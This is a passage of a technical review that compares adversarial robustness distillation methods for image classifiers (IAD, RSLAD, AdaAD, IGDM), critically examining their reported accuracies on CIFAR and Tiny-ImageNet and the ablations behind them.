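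IAD-II extends AKD2, a method that Chen and colleagues designed to reduce robust overfitting. AKD2 trains the student on an attacked image x′ with three targets: the hard label, the robust teacher's output on x′ and a second, ordinary teacher's output on x′. IAD-II multiplies the robust teacher's term by α and adds the same self term as IAD-I. Unlike IAD-I, it therefore reduces the robust teacher's weight when that teacher fails on x′, which makes sense because the student is trained to match the teacher's output on that same image.

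Both versions have a warm-up period in which α is fixed at 1 and the self term is switched off. Early in training the student is often wrong under attack, so its own outputs are a poor target. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasts 60 of 200 epochs in IAD-I and 40 in IAD-II. The length of the warm-up made little difference to IAD-I's AutoAttack accuracy, which stayed between 48.37% and 48.66% when Zhu and colleagues tried five lengths from 0 to 80 epochs.

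IAD-I takes 182 seconds per epoch on a ResNet-18, compared with 156 for ARD, and uses about a fifth more memory. IAD has to run the teacher at every training step because α depends on the attacked image, whereas ARD can use teacher outputs stored in advance.

### Results with equal-sized teachers

The main experiments use the same architecture for each student and its teacher, so they test whether distillation can improve a network rather than shrink it. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. The Tiny-ImageNet networks are a variant of ResNet-18.

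| Dataset and network | Teacher's training | Teacher | ARD | IAD-I | IAD-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 83.06 / 46.70 | 83.13 / 48.05 | 82.09 / 48.66 | 83.21 / 48.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.26 / 49.47 | 81.50 / 49.92 | 80.63 / 50.17 | 83.76 / 48.91 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 85.24 / 50.37 | 83.39 / 51.57 | 84.21 / 52.11 | 85.09 / 52.29 |
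| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 82.90 / 52.00 | 83.60 / 52.08 | 83.06 / 52.68 | 85.68 / 51.85 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 56.21 / 21.55 | 56.65 / 23.34 | 55.53 / 23.66 | 57.26 / 24.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 54.01 / 23.46 | 55.82 / 25.36 | 55.19 / 25.84 | 57.08 / 24.45 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 59.75 / 27.46 | 58.84 / 27.96 | 57.78 / 28.39 | 60.72 / 27.89 |
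| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 59.14 / 26.53 | 58.63 / 27.92 | 57.61 / 28.63 | 60.82 / 28.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-AT | 46.16 / 18.04 | 47.34 / 17.60 | 46.14 / 19.16 | 49.52 / 18.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 46.12 / 15.86 | 49.60 / 17.26 | 47.58 / 17.66 | 48.10 / 17.82 |

IAD-I is more robust than ARD in all ten rows, by an average of 0.6 points. It is less accurate on clean images in nine rows, by an average of 0.9 points over all ten. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated runs, and a gap of 0.25 or 0.6 points in a single row could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for a lead in all ten. The largest lead, 1.56 points on Tiny-ImageNet, is also the least certain, because the paper gives two different hard-label weights for IAD-I on that dataset (0.9 and 0.1).

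IAD-II usually has the higher clean accuracy of the two, probably because of the ordinary teacher. It beats AKD2 under AutoAttack in nine of the ten settings, mostly by half a point or less. But with TRADES teachers on CIFAR-10, its students are slightly less robust than the teachers.

### What the self term adds

Because IAD-I never reduces the teacher's weight, its lead over ARD must come from the self term. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant that reduces this weight by multiplying the teacher's term by α. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 83.33%, but PGD-20 accuracy fell from 52.14% to 51.77%. In AKD2, PGD-20 accuracy rose by only 0.13 points when the robust teacher was given less weight where it was wrong, without a self term. These results offer little support for the idea that students do worse because they follow an unreliable teacher too closely.

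Another experiment used a constant in place of 1 − α. The students below are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the PGD-AT teacher. The CW attack uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the true class's score only with the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Weight on the self term | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARD) | 83.13% | 51.36% | 50.37% |
| 1 − α (IAD-I) | 82.09% | 52.14% | 50.74% |
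| 0.5 | 81.46% | 52.77% | 50.67% |
| 1 | 80.04% | 54.14% | 50.88% |
| 2 | 77.59% | 55.64% | 50.72% |
| 4 | 77.34% | 55.78% | 51.29% |

At a weight of 4, the student gains 4.4 points under PGD-20 but only 0.9 under CW, and loses almost 6 points of clean accuracy. Most of the PGD gain is therefore probably not real robustness. A strong self term rewards outputs that hardly change, and the easiest way to get them is to make every output less confident. When the wrong classes have similar probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards all of them, which weakens PGD. CW is less affected because its loss targets only the highest-scoring wrong class.

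Changing β gives similar results. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 in IAD-I increased PGD-20 accuracy from 51.49% to 52.64% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 48.26% and 48.73% with no trend.

None of these tests shows that the teacher's confidence is a good way to set the weight. A fair test would compare 1 − α with a constant equal to the average of 1 − α over the training images. The smallest constant in the table is 0.5, and 1 − α would be below that even if the teacher's probability were only 0.01.

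### Two versions of IAD

An early version of the paper had a single method, with this loss:

α · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + (1 − α) · KL( S(x) ‖ S(x′) )

With this loss, the student relies more on its own outputs as it relies less on the teacher's, as the three cases suggest it should. Raising β from 0.01 to 1 did improve AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 48.20% to 49.21%, but clean accuracy fell sharply, from 83.16% to 78.61%. This is the best evidence that relying less on the teacher can improve robustness.

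The early version also reported much larger leads for IAD over ARD. For WideResNets with a PGD-AT teacher, Zhu and colleagues reported AutoAttack accuracies of 16.36% for ARD and 29.11% for IAD on CIFAR-100, and 4.17% and 18.74% on Tiny-ImageNet. They attributed ARD's poor results to its full trust in the teacher. In the final version, ARD reaches 27.96% and 17.60% in the same two settings, still without a self term, so full trust cannot have been the main cause of its low early scores. IAD's leads shrank from 13 and 15 points to 0.4 and 1.6 because the baseline's results improved.

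Most later comparisons include a row labelled "IAD", which may not be IAD-I. Zi and colleagues list the loss from the early version and replaced the equal-sized teacher with a WideResNet-34-10. Their ResNet-18 student scored 49.10% under AutoAttack with IAD and 49.19% with ARD. A larger teacher may itself narrow the gap between the methods, because if it withstands more of the student's attacks, α moves closer to 1 and IAD becomes almost the same as ARD. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used WideResNet teachers, and the two methods' ResNet-18 students were again within 0.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10.

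## RSLAD: teacher outputs in place of all hard labels

IAD changes how much the student relies on its teacher, but its attack still uses the true class, as ARD's does. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), by Zi and colleagues, replaces the true class with the teacher's output on the clean image in both the attack and the student's loss. RSLAD has since become a common baseline, and Lee and Chung used it for most of their analysis of good and bad teachers.

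### Adversarial training as distillation

Zi and colleagues developed RSLAD by treating earlier methods as forms of distillation. PGD-AT has no teacher. In TRADES, the network is its own teacher, because its output on the clean image is the label for the attacked image. ARD has a separate teacher but still uses the hard label in its attack and, when α is below 1, also in its outer loss.

| Method | Teacher | Inner attack maximises | Outer loss |
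|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | None | CE(y, f(x′)) | CE(y, f(x′)) |
| TRADES | The network itself | KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) | CE(y, f(x)) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) |
| ARD | A separate robust network | CE(y, S(x′)) | α · τ² · KL( T_τ(x) ‖ S_τ(x′) ) + (1 − α) · CE(y, S_τ(x)) |
| RSLAD | A separate robust network | KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) | α · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + (1 − α) · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) ) |

Zi and colleagues argue that robustness improves steadily from PGD-AT to TRADES to ARD because the methods make increasing use of robust soft labels. Their results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, a MobileNetV2 trained with the three methods reaches 46.32%, 47.17% and 48.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a ResNet-18 reaches 45.83%, 49.23% and 49.19%, so ARD's separate teacher gives it no gain over TRADES. The methods also differ in their attacks and in whether they train on clean images, so comparing them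 doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

### The attack and the loss

RSLAD's attack looks for the permitted image x′ on which the student's output is furthest from the teacher's output on the clean image. It starts from a very small random displacement and takes ten steps of 2/255. (The main equation in the paper misprints the attack as a divergence between the two networks' outputs on the clean image, which would leave nothing to maximise. The paper's table of losses has the correct form.)

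The KL divergence here is almost the same thing as ARD's cross-entropy:

KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) = − Σ_i T_i(x) · log S_i(x′) + Σ_i T_i(x) · log T_i(x)

The last sum does not depend on x′, so it does not affect the attack. The rest is cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the hard label. The two attacks therefore differ only in the label, but this can reverse their direction. Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, and the student gives 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. ARD's attack lowers the student's score for cat. RSLAD's attack raises it, because the student is already more confident than the teacher and raising the score increases the difference between them. Overconfidence in the right answer is not a mistake, so RSLAD's attack is partly a search for disagreement with the teacher rather than for mistakes. When the student gives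 cat less than 0.72, which is likely once an attack has made progress, both attacks lower the score.

The outer loss then trains the student to match T(x) on both x and x′. Zi and colleagues varied the ratio of the attacked-image term to the clean-image term for a ResNet-18 student. Accuracy under PGD rose quickly until the two terms had equal weight, then levelled off at about 55.9%. The best ratio was 5 to 1, or an α of about 0.83. Equal weights ruined robustness in ARD, where the clean-image term uses hard labels, but both terms in RSLAD use T(x) as their target.

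Using the same target also removes the problem caused by PyTorch's KL function dividing by the number of classes. The division shrinks both of RSLAD's terms equally, so it affects only the size of the whole loss. Zi and colleagues multiply the loss by 10 on CIFAR-100 to keep it on the same scale as on CIFAR-10.

The label stays the same however the attack changes the image. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced the later method AdaAD, argues that this fixed label makes the student too smooth. Zi and colleagues tried using the teacher's output on the attacked image instead. With that label in every term, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.49% to 49.79% and clean accuracy from 83.38% to 78.86%. Most of the drop in AutoAttack accuracy came from using the new label to generate the attack, since accuracy was 51.26% when they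 changed the label only in the attacked-image term of the outer loss.

### Why the temperature is 1

Zi and colleagues fix the temperature at 1 because they found temperature scaling unnecessary with robust soft labels, though they report no comparison of temperatures. It is probably unnecessary because a robust network is much less certain than an ordinary one, so its probabilities for wrong classes are already large enough to influence training.

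A high temperature can also remove useful distinctions by making the probabilities nearly equal. *LTD* (2021) simulated a two-class problem in which 3% of the examples were ambiguous. Slightly softened labels were closer to the true probabilities than hard labels were, even when 1% of the softened labels were wrong, but results worsened as higher temperatures made the labels more uniform. ARD limits this harm by flattening the student's output along with the teacher's, and its accuracy showed no trend with temperature.

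### Three kinds of soft label

To test whether the teacher has to be robust, Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD's attack and loss and changed only the labels. One set of labels came from the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 and a second from an ordinary teacher. The third used no teacher but label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the true class and divides it equally among the others. PGD here uses the TRADES settings.

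| Source of the labels | Clean, best checkpoint | PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 53.12% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 47.12% | 42.87% | 42.08% |

Robust soft labels give higher robust accuracy than smoothed labels, by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint and 7.4 at the last, so much of their advantage comes from reducing robust overfitting. They also lower clean accuracy by about 2 points.

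Zi and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that smoothed labels cannot improve robustness. The student with smoothed labels is 2 points more robust than their PGD-AT network (45.83%) and 2 points more accurate on clean images. The comparison is not well controlled, because PGD-AT has no clean-image term and trained for 100 epochs instead of 300. They did not run RSLAD's loss with hard labels, which would have shown how much softening the labels contributes on its own.

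The ordinary teacher's labels are worse than smoothed ones even though they come from a trained network. The three labels for an ambiguous cat might look like this:

| Source of the label | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary teacher | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Label smoothing gives every cat image the same label, even if one cat resembles a dog and another is unmistakable. An ordinary teacher's labels differ between images, but they are nearly hard labels, and they reflect patterns that an attacker can erase. A robust teacher can't rely on those patterns, so its label for an image reflects how confidently a network can classify it, and which classes it might confuse, using only features that survive an attack.

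That is a more realistic target for a student under attack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* similarly calls hard labels noisy in adversarial training because they do not change when the attack shifts the images. A hard label sets full certainty as the target for every attacked image, however ambiguous, and a student can get closer to that on the training set only by memorising. This would explain why the students trained with smoothed labels, whose targets are nearly as certain for every image, lose 4 points between the best and last checkpoints.

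Similarity between classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) trained ResNet-18 students on attacked images with a mixture of hard labels and a teacher's outputs. With a robust ResNet-18 teacher, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.9 on CIFAR-100, and they attribute the larger gain to the many similar classes in CIFAR-100. But an ordinary teacher also learns which classes are similar, such as maples and oaks. With an ordinary teacher, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.91% to about 62%, while AutoAttack accuracy went from 19.67% to between 19.56% and 21.23%, depending on the mixture.

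### How much ordinary labels harm

In Zi and colleagues' experiment, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one costs 8.6 points under AutoAttack. Other experiments found much less harm. Maroto and colleagues also tested RSLAD on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 networks as both teacher and student:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 84.22% | 46.99% |
| RSLAD, ordinary teacher | 85.47% | 46.11% |
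| RSLAD, ordinary teacher, early stopping and some hard labels | 85.47% | 46.39% |
| RSLAD, robust teacher, early stopping and some hard labels | 82.60% | 47.31% |

Here the ordinary teacher lowers the student's score by less than 1 point compared with PGD-AT, and the robust teacher raises it by only 0.3. Several differences could explain the gap. Maroto and colleagues' robust teacher was a small PGD-AT network, much weaker than the TRADES WideResNet. Their ordinary teacher was also smaller, which may have helped, since Goldblum and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-18 was a better teacher than an ordinary WideResNet by 2 points. The students trained for 50 epochs instead of 300, which left less time to overfit. Maroto and colleagues also define the attacked image with hard-label cross-entropy and describe no separate attack for RSLAD. If they used that attack throughout, they tested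 only RSLAD's outer loss.

They also varied the share of hard labels in RSLAD's targets. Increasing it made the student more accurate on clean images but less robust, whether or not the teacher was robust. They recommend a roughly equal mixture of hard labels and teacher outputs as the best compromise. Leaving out hard labels entirely, as RSLAD does, therefore favours robustness over clean accuracy.

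Even an ordinary teacher can be useful if another term in the loss rewards stability. In *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024) matched a ResNet-18 student to an ordinary ResNet-18 on both clean and attacked images, much as RSLAD does. They added a term that penalises differences between the student's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image, and gave it five times the weight of each teacher term. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, their students averaged 86.33% clean and 50.56% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.09% and 50.26% for TRADES.

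The gain in robustness is small and depends on comparing raw scores by their squared differences. When Al-Najjar and colleagues instead compared probabilities by KL divergence, as RSLAD does, AutoAttack accuracy was 1.1 points lower, below that of TRADES. The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing. Their results suggest that an ordinary teacher's labels do the most harm when nothing else teaches the student to withstand attacks. With a separate stability term, the student's target under attack is partly its own clean output, which is easier to match than a label close to 1.

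### Separating the attack from the loss

RSLAD changes both the attack and the outer loss used in ARD. To find out which change matters more, Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students for 300 epochs with each of the four combinations of attack and outer loss, using the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher.

| Attack | Outer loss | Clean | PGD, Mądry settings | PGD, TRADES settings | AutoAttack |
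|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 52.36% | 54.49% | 49.70% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.70% | 52.99% | 54.84% | 50.35% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.44% | 53.10% | 55.01% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 54.24% | 55.94% | 51.49% |

Under AutoAttack, RSLAD's attack alone adds 0.65 points and its outer loss alone adds 0.24, and Zi and colleagues conclude that the attack matters more. Under both versions of PGD, however, the outer loss adds more than the attack. The two variants differ by at most 0.4 points, and Zi and colleagues do not report repeated runs. When Maroto and colleagues trained similar students four times each with their own method, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was mostly between 0.1 and 0.6 points. It is therefore unclear whether the attack or the outer loss contributes more.

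Both changes together add 1.79 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects, possibly because only the full method uses the same measure for the attack and the training loss. The attack then finds the images with the highest loss, and adversarial training is meant to minimise the loss on those images. In the mixed versions, the attack and the loss differ in their labels, their temperature or both. But only the full method loses clean accuracy, about 1 point, so part of its extra robustness may come from the usual tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness.

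The ablation is weaker evidence about hard labels than it seems. Zi and colleagues report using ARD's original settings, which on CIFAR-10 include an α of 1, and this already removes the hard label from the outer loss. If they did use those settings, the combination of ARD's loss and RSLAD's attack uses no hard labels, yet it is 1.1 points less robust than RSLAD. That 1.1-point difference must then come from RSLAD's lower temperature and added clean-image term.

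Training time accounts for another part of RSLAD's lead. In the main comparison, RSLAD trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200, and RSLAD led by 2.3 points under AutoAttack. With 300 epochs, ARD's best checkpoint improved from 49.19% to 49.70%, which reduces the lead to 1.8 points. Longer training hurt PGD-AT, whose best checkpoint fell from 45.83% to 44.73% and whose last checkpoint reached only 40.99%. In the 300-epoch runs, accuracy fell from the best checkpoint to the last by 3.7 points for PGD-AT, 1.9 for TRADES, 1.0 for ARD and 0.2 for RSLAD.

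### The conflict with ARD's appendix

Goldblum and colleagues had already tried RSLAD's two main components, the KL attack and the clean-image KL term, as changes to ARD, without success. They give no figures for either variant, so it is unknown how much their results disagree with RSLAD's.

The conflict over the attack may be only noise. In Zi and colleagues' ablation, RSLAD's attack alone improved PGD accuracy by 0.35 to 0.63 points. Goldblum and colleagues' results at five temperatures varied by 1.65 points with no trend, so they could easily have missed an effect that small. Zi and colleagues saw the larger gain only when they made both changes, and Goldblum and colleagues do not report trying them together.

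Temperature may also have weakened the KL attack. Goldblum and colleagues do not say which temperature they used for it, but their default on CIFAR-10 was 30. At that temperature all the probabilities are nearly equal, so changing the score of an implausible class increases the KL divergence about as much as changing the score of a likely one. On a picture of a cat, the attack can then use its limited perturbation to change the difference between the truck and frog scores. At temperature 1, classes with tiny probabilities have little effect on the attack.

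The sharp loss of robustness that Goldblum and colleagues saw with the clean-image term is harder to explain. Zi and colleagues found that such a term lowers robustness when it outweighs the attacked-image term, and Goldblum and colleagues do not state its weight. The other differences are weaker candidates:

- **Teacher.** Both groups mainly used a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, although Goldblum and colleagues do not name the teacher for these variants. Zi and colleagues also tried a WideResNet trained with PGD-AT and small perturbations to its weights, and their student's AutoAttack accuracy was almost unchanged, at 51.62%. Much larger teachers did make their students less robust, an effect they named robust saturation.
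- **Training length.** Goldblum and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. All four students in the ablation trained for 300, so length can't explain the differences between them, though RSLAD's changes might matter less in a shorter run.
- **Test.** Goldblum and colleagues used PGD-20, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. But RSLAD's changes helped under PGD too, so the test alone can't account for the disagreement.

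Studies of adversarial training without a separate teacher give mixed results for the KL attack. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) found it less effective than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested both attacks with TRADES and found that cross-entropy produced the more robust network when training data was limited, while KL did so when there was more data. In TRADES, however, the KL attack measures distance from the network's own changing output, which is a poor guide early in training. RSLAD measures it from the output of a trained robust teacher, so the attack may work better there.

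## AdaAD and later methods: teacher labels at the attacked image

In ARD and RSLAD, the teacher labels only the clean image, and the student learns to give that same output on altered versions of it. Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD) instead uses the teacher's output on the altered image as the label. IAD-II had already done this in part of its loss, but its attack did not use the teacher. AdaAD's attack does, searching for the altered image on which the teacher and student disagree most.

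### The argument against a fixed label

Suppose the teacher assigns a clean photograph probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, and assigns a slightly altered version 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02. RSLAD trains the student to output the teacher's clean-image probabilities on both images, whereas AdaAD trains it to output the teacher's altered-image probabilities on the altered image.

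Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* that using a single label for a whole neighbourhood makes the student too smooth. It trains the student to give the same output everywhere within 8/255 of the image, although even a robust teacher's output varies there. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have zero loss under AdaAD but a positive loss under RSLAD, because T(x) and T(x′) differ, and further RSLAD training would push it to vary less than the teacher does. Huang and colleagues think this extra smoothness lowers clean accuracy.

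A weak point in this argument is that some of the variation in the teacher's outputs across the neighbourhood is just vulnerability to attack. A change of 8/255 does not turn a cat into a dog, so the correct answer stays the same. When the altered image fools the teacher, AdaAD trains the student to make the same mistake. The harm depends on how often the attack finds such images.

### AdaAD's attack and loss

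Ideally, the student would match the teacher on every permitted version of every image, but there are far too many to check. AdaAD reduces the largest difference instead. If the networks nearly agree at the point where they differ most, they nearly agree everywhere else in the neighbourhood. The inner attack and the outer loss therefore use the same quantity:

inner attack: x′ = the permitted image that maximises KL( T(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

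outer loss: KL( T(x′) ‖ S(x′) )

Neither uses the hard label. PGD does the search, and since it may miss the true maximum, the loss only estimates the largest difference.

The full outer loss also has a clean-image term, KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) ), with weight 1 − α, but Huang and colleagues set α to 1, which removes it. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) tested other values of α in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*. On CIFAR-100, giving the clean-image term three-quarters of the weight raised a ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy from 64.43% to 66.48% but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from about 28% to 25.51%.

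AdaAD takes a lot of computation because the teacher's output changes during the attack. In RSLAD, T(x) is a constant, so the attack needs only the student's gradient. In AdaAD, changing a pixel changes both networks' outputs, so the gradient of the KL divergence runs through both, and each of the ten attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through each network. By Goldblum and colleagues' count, a WideResNet-34-10 needs about 12 times as many operations per image as a ResNet-18, so the teacher accounts for most of the computation.

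Lee and colleagues timed AdaAD on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. An epoch took 12.12 minutes, compared with 2.42 minutes when the attack used only the student. Huang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, which at these speeds would take about 40 hours instead of 8. AdaAD also nearly doubled memory use, from 2,634 to 4,900 MB.

### Results at the usual radius

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with two WideResNet teachers. They also combined AdaAD with IAD's self term and called the result AdaIAD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

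| Network | WideResNet-34-20 teacher | WideResNet-34-10 teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 86.03 / 57.71 | 87.20 / 51.79 |
| ARD student | 84.03 / 48.07 | 84.04 / 48.62 |
| IAD student | 84.71 / 49.85 | 83.19 / 48.82 |
| RSLAD student | 83.52 / 48.66 | 83.60 / 48.45 |
| AdaAD student | 85.58 / 51.37 | 86.75 / 50.06 |
| AdaIAD student | 85.04 / 52.96 | 87.08 / 50.74 |

With both teachers, AdaAD beats RSLAD by 2 to 3 points in clean accuracy and 1.6 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack, so it does not improve one at the expense of the other. But Huang and colleagues changed the RSLAD baseline from the published method by setting α to 1, which removes the clean-image term, and training for 200 epochs instead of 300.

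The results on CIFAR-100 are less clear. AdaAD's ResNet-18 student was 2.6 points more accurate than RSLAD's on clean images but 1 point less robust under AutoAttack (26.74% against 27.77%). With a MobileNetV2 student, AdaAD was 1.4 points more robust than RSLAD in Huang and colleagues' experiments but 1.8 points less robust in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used the same teacher and student architecture. A very small student may be unable to copy how the teacher's output varies around each image, in which case a constant label could be easier to match.

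AdaIAD's lead over AdaAD also did not replicate. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the WideResNet-34-20 teacher, AdaAD scored 52.47% and AdaIAD 52.30%, compared with 51.37% and 52.96% originally. Differences of about a percentage point between these methods can evidently come from implementation or chance.

### A larger search radius

Adversarial training normally uses the same limit on image changes in training as in testing. Huang and colleagues argue that AdaAD can use a larger limit in training. With a fixed label, a larger limit makes the task harder, because the student must give the original answer on much more heavily altered images, and a small network lacks the capacity to do so. AdaAD instead uses the teacher's output on the altered image as the label. If the teacher assigns a lower probability to "cat" on a heavily altered picture of a cat, the student only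 has to match that lower probability.

One experiment trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and always tested them at 8/255. As the training limit rose from 8/255 to 32/255, AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.06% to 52.86% with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and from 51.37% to 54.23% with the WideResNet-34-20 teacher, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With a training limit of 32/255, PGD-AT, TRADES, ARD, IAD, RSLAD and another distillation baseline all fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% AutoAttack accuracy.

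Huang and colleagues report the 54.23% in their abstract. It comes from a ResNet-18 student trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 32/255 and a WideResNet-34-20 teacher. The teacher was trained with LTD, a method that uses soft labels in adversarial training. The student's training images were augmented only with random crops and flips. Huang and colleagues compare the result with the 52.48% of the best ResNet-18 then on RobustBench without additional data augmentation. At the usual training radius, AdaAD's student would have been about a point below that model.

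The effective radius may be smaller than 32/255. Huang and colleagues' default attack takes ten steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by at most 20/255 from where it starts. Unless they also enlarged the steps, the attack could not reach much of the wider region.

With the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, the student trained at 32/255 was about one percentage point more robust than the teacher (52.86% against 51.79%). A perfect copy would only have matched the teacher, so the gain must have come from differences between the two. For example, the student may have smoothed over small regions where the teacher is wrong, which would mean that some extra smoothness is useful.

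### Why attacked-image labels had failed before

Goldblum and colleagues had tried using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the label in ARD, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. AdaAD differs from that experiment mainly in its attack. ARD's attack searches for an image that the student gets wrong, but the same image may also fool the teacher and make its label wrong. AdaAD's attack searches for an image on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ, so it tends to avoid images that fool both networks in the same way. It favours images that only the student gets wrong, where the teacher's labels are most useful.

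An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept AdaAD's label but replaced its attack with PGD on the student alone. On CIFAR-100, this change lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 to 3.5 points with three teachers, and the students were less robust than RSLAD's in all three cases.

*MMARD* provides a closer comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same attack as AdaAD in that method, and also tested the attack with the outer losses of older methods. Their experiments and those of Zi and colleagues share a ResNet-18 student, the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 teacher and CIFAR-10, so together they cover all four combinations of attack and label:

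| Attack | Label for the attacked image | Tested by | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD's | T(x) | Zi and colleagues | 83.38% | 51.49% |
| RSLAD's | T(x′) | Zi and colleagues | – | 51.26% |
| AdaAD's | T(x) | Wang and colleagues | 84.38% | 51.71% |
| AdaAD's | T(x′), without a clean-image term | Wang and colleagues | 84.06% | 52.05% |

Taking the teacher's label at the attacked image lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 points with RSLAD's attack and raises it by 0.3 points with AdaAD's. This is the expected pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The last row is essentially AdaAD, and its total lead over RSLAD is 0.6 points, much less than Huang and colleagues reported.

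The gain in clean accuracy is more consistent and comes from the attack. Adding AdaAD's attack to RSLAD raised clean accuracy by 1 point even though the label was still T(x). Adding it to ARD and IAD raised clean accuracy by about 2 points each and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 and 0.4 points, respectively. The student probably trains on milder images, since the image where it disagrees most with the teacher is not always the one it does worst on. If so, AdaAD's higher clean accuracy is weak evidence that fixed labels make students too smooth.

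In their other test of attacked-image labels, Zi and colleagues used T(x′) in every term of RSLAD, and clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. The student therefore also learned to give the teacher's attacked-image output on the clean image, which would explain most of the drop. AdaAD never trains the student to do this.

Goldblum and colleagues' result may not hold in general for ARD's kind of attack, either. When Lee and colleagues used the student-only attack, the attacked-image label still gave slightly higher robustness than ARD with each of the three teachers. Goldblum and colleagues report no figures for their variant, and their much higher temperature may also have affected the result.

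### IGDM: matching the teacher's input gradients

AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher at one point in each image's neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues' Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM) also trains the student to match how the teacher's raw scores change as the image changes. IGDM is a loss term that can be added to ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD or another method.

IGDM relies on robust networks being almost linear close to an image. Let z(x) be a network's raw scores and G(x) its input gradients, which give the rate at which each score changes with each pixel value. For a small change δ,

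z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + G(x) · δ

Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and found that, for three robust teachers, the error of this approximation was between 1.2% and 1.6% of the size of the output. The error kept growing during ordinary training but stayed small throughout adversarial training and ARD. The test favours linearity because random noise is much milder than an attack and because the error is measured relative to the whole output. The same error may still be large relative to the change in the output.

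If both networks are nearly linear, the distance between their outputs at x + δ has a simple upper bound:

‖ z_T(x + δ) − z_S(x + δ) ‖ ≤ ‖ z_T(x) − z_S(x) ‖ + ‖ ( G_T(x) − G_S(x) ) · δ ‖

A student that matches the teacher's scores on the clean image and the teacher's gradients there will therefore match its scores nearby as well.

The obvious way to match the student's gradients to the teacher's is to penalise the difference between them, much as Shao and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues added this penalty to ARD and varied its weight by a factor of 10,000. AutoAttack accuracy never rose above 25.33%, compared with 24.77% for ARD alone, and it fell to 19.18% at the highest weight. Lee and colleagues think raw gradients are too much like individual pixels to be a good training target.

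IGDM gets the same information from outputs alone. It runs each network on two images, one with the perturbation added and one with it subtracted:

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + G(x) · δ

z(x − δ) ≈ z(x) − G(x) · δ

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels z(x) and leaves 2G(x) · δ. The loss compares this difference for the two networks:

IGDM loss = D( z_T(x + δ) − z_T(x − δ), z_S(x + δ) − z_S(x − δ) )

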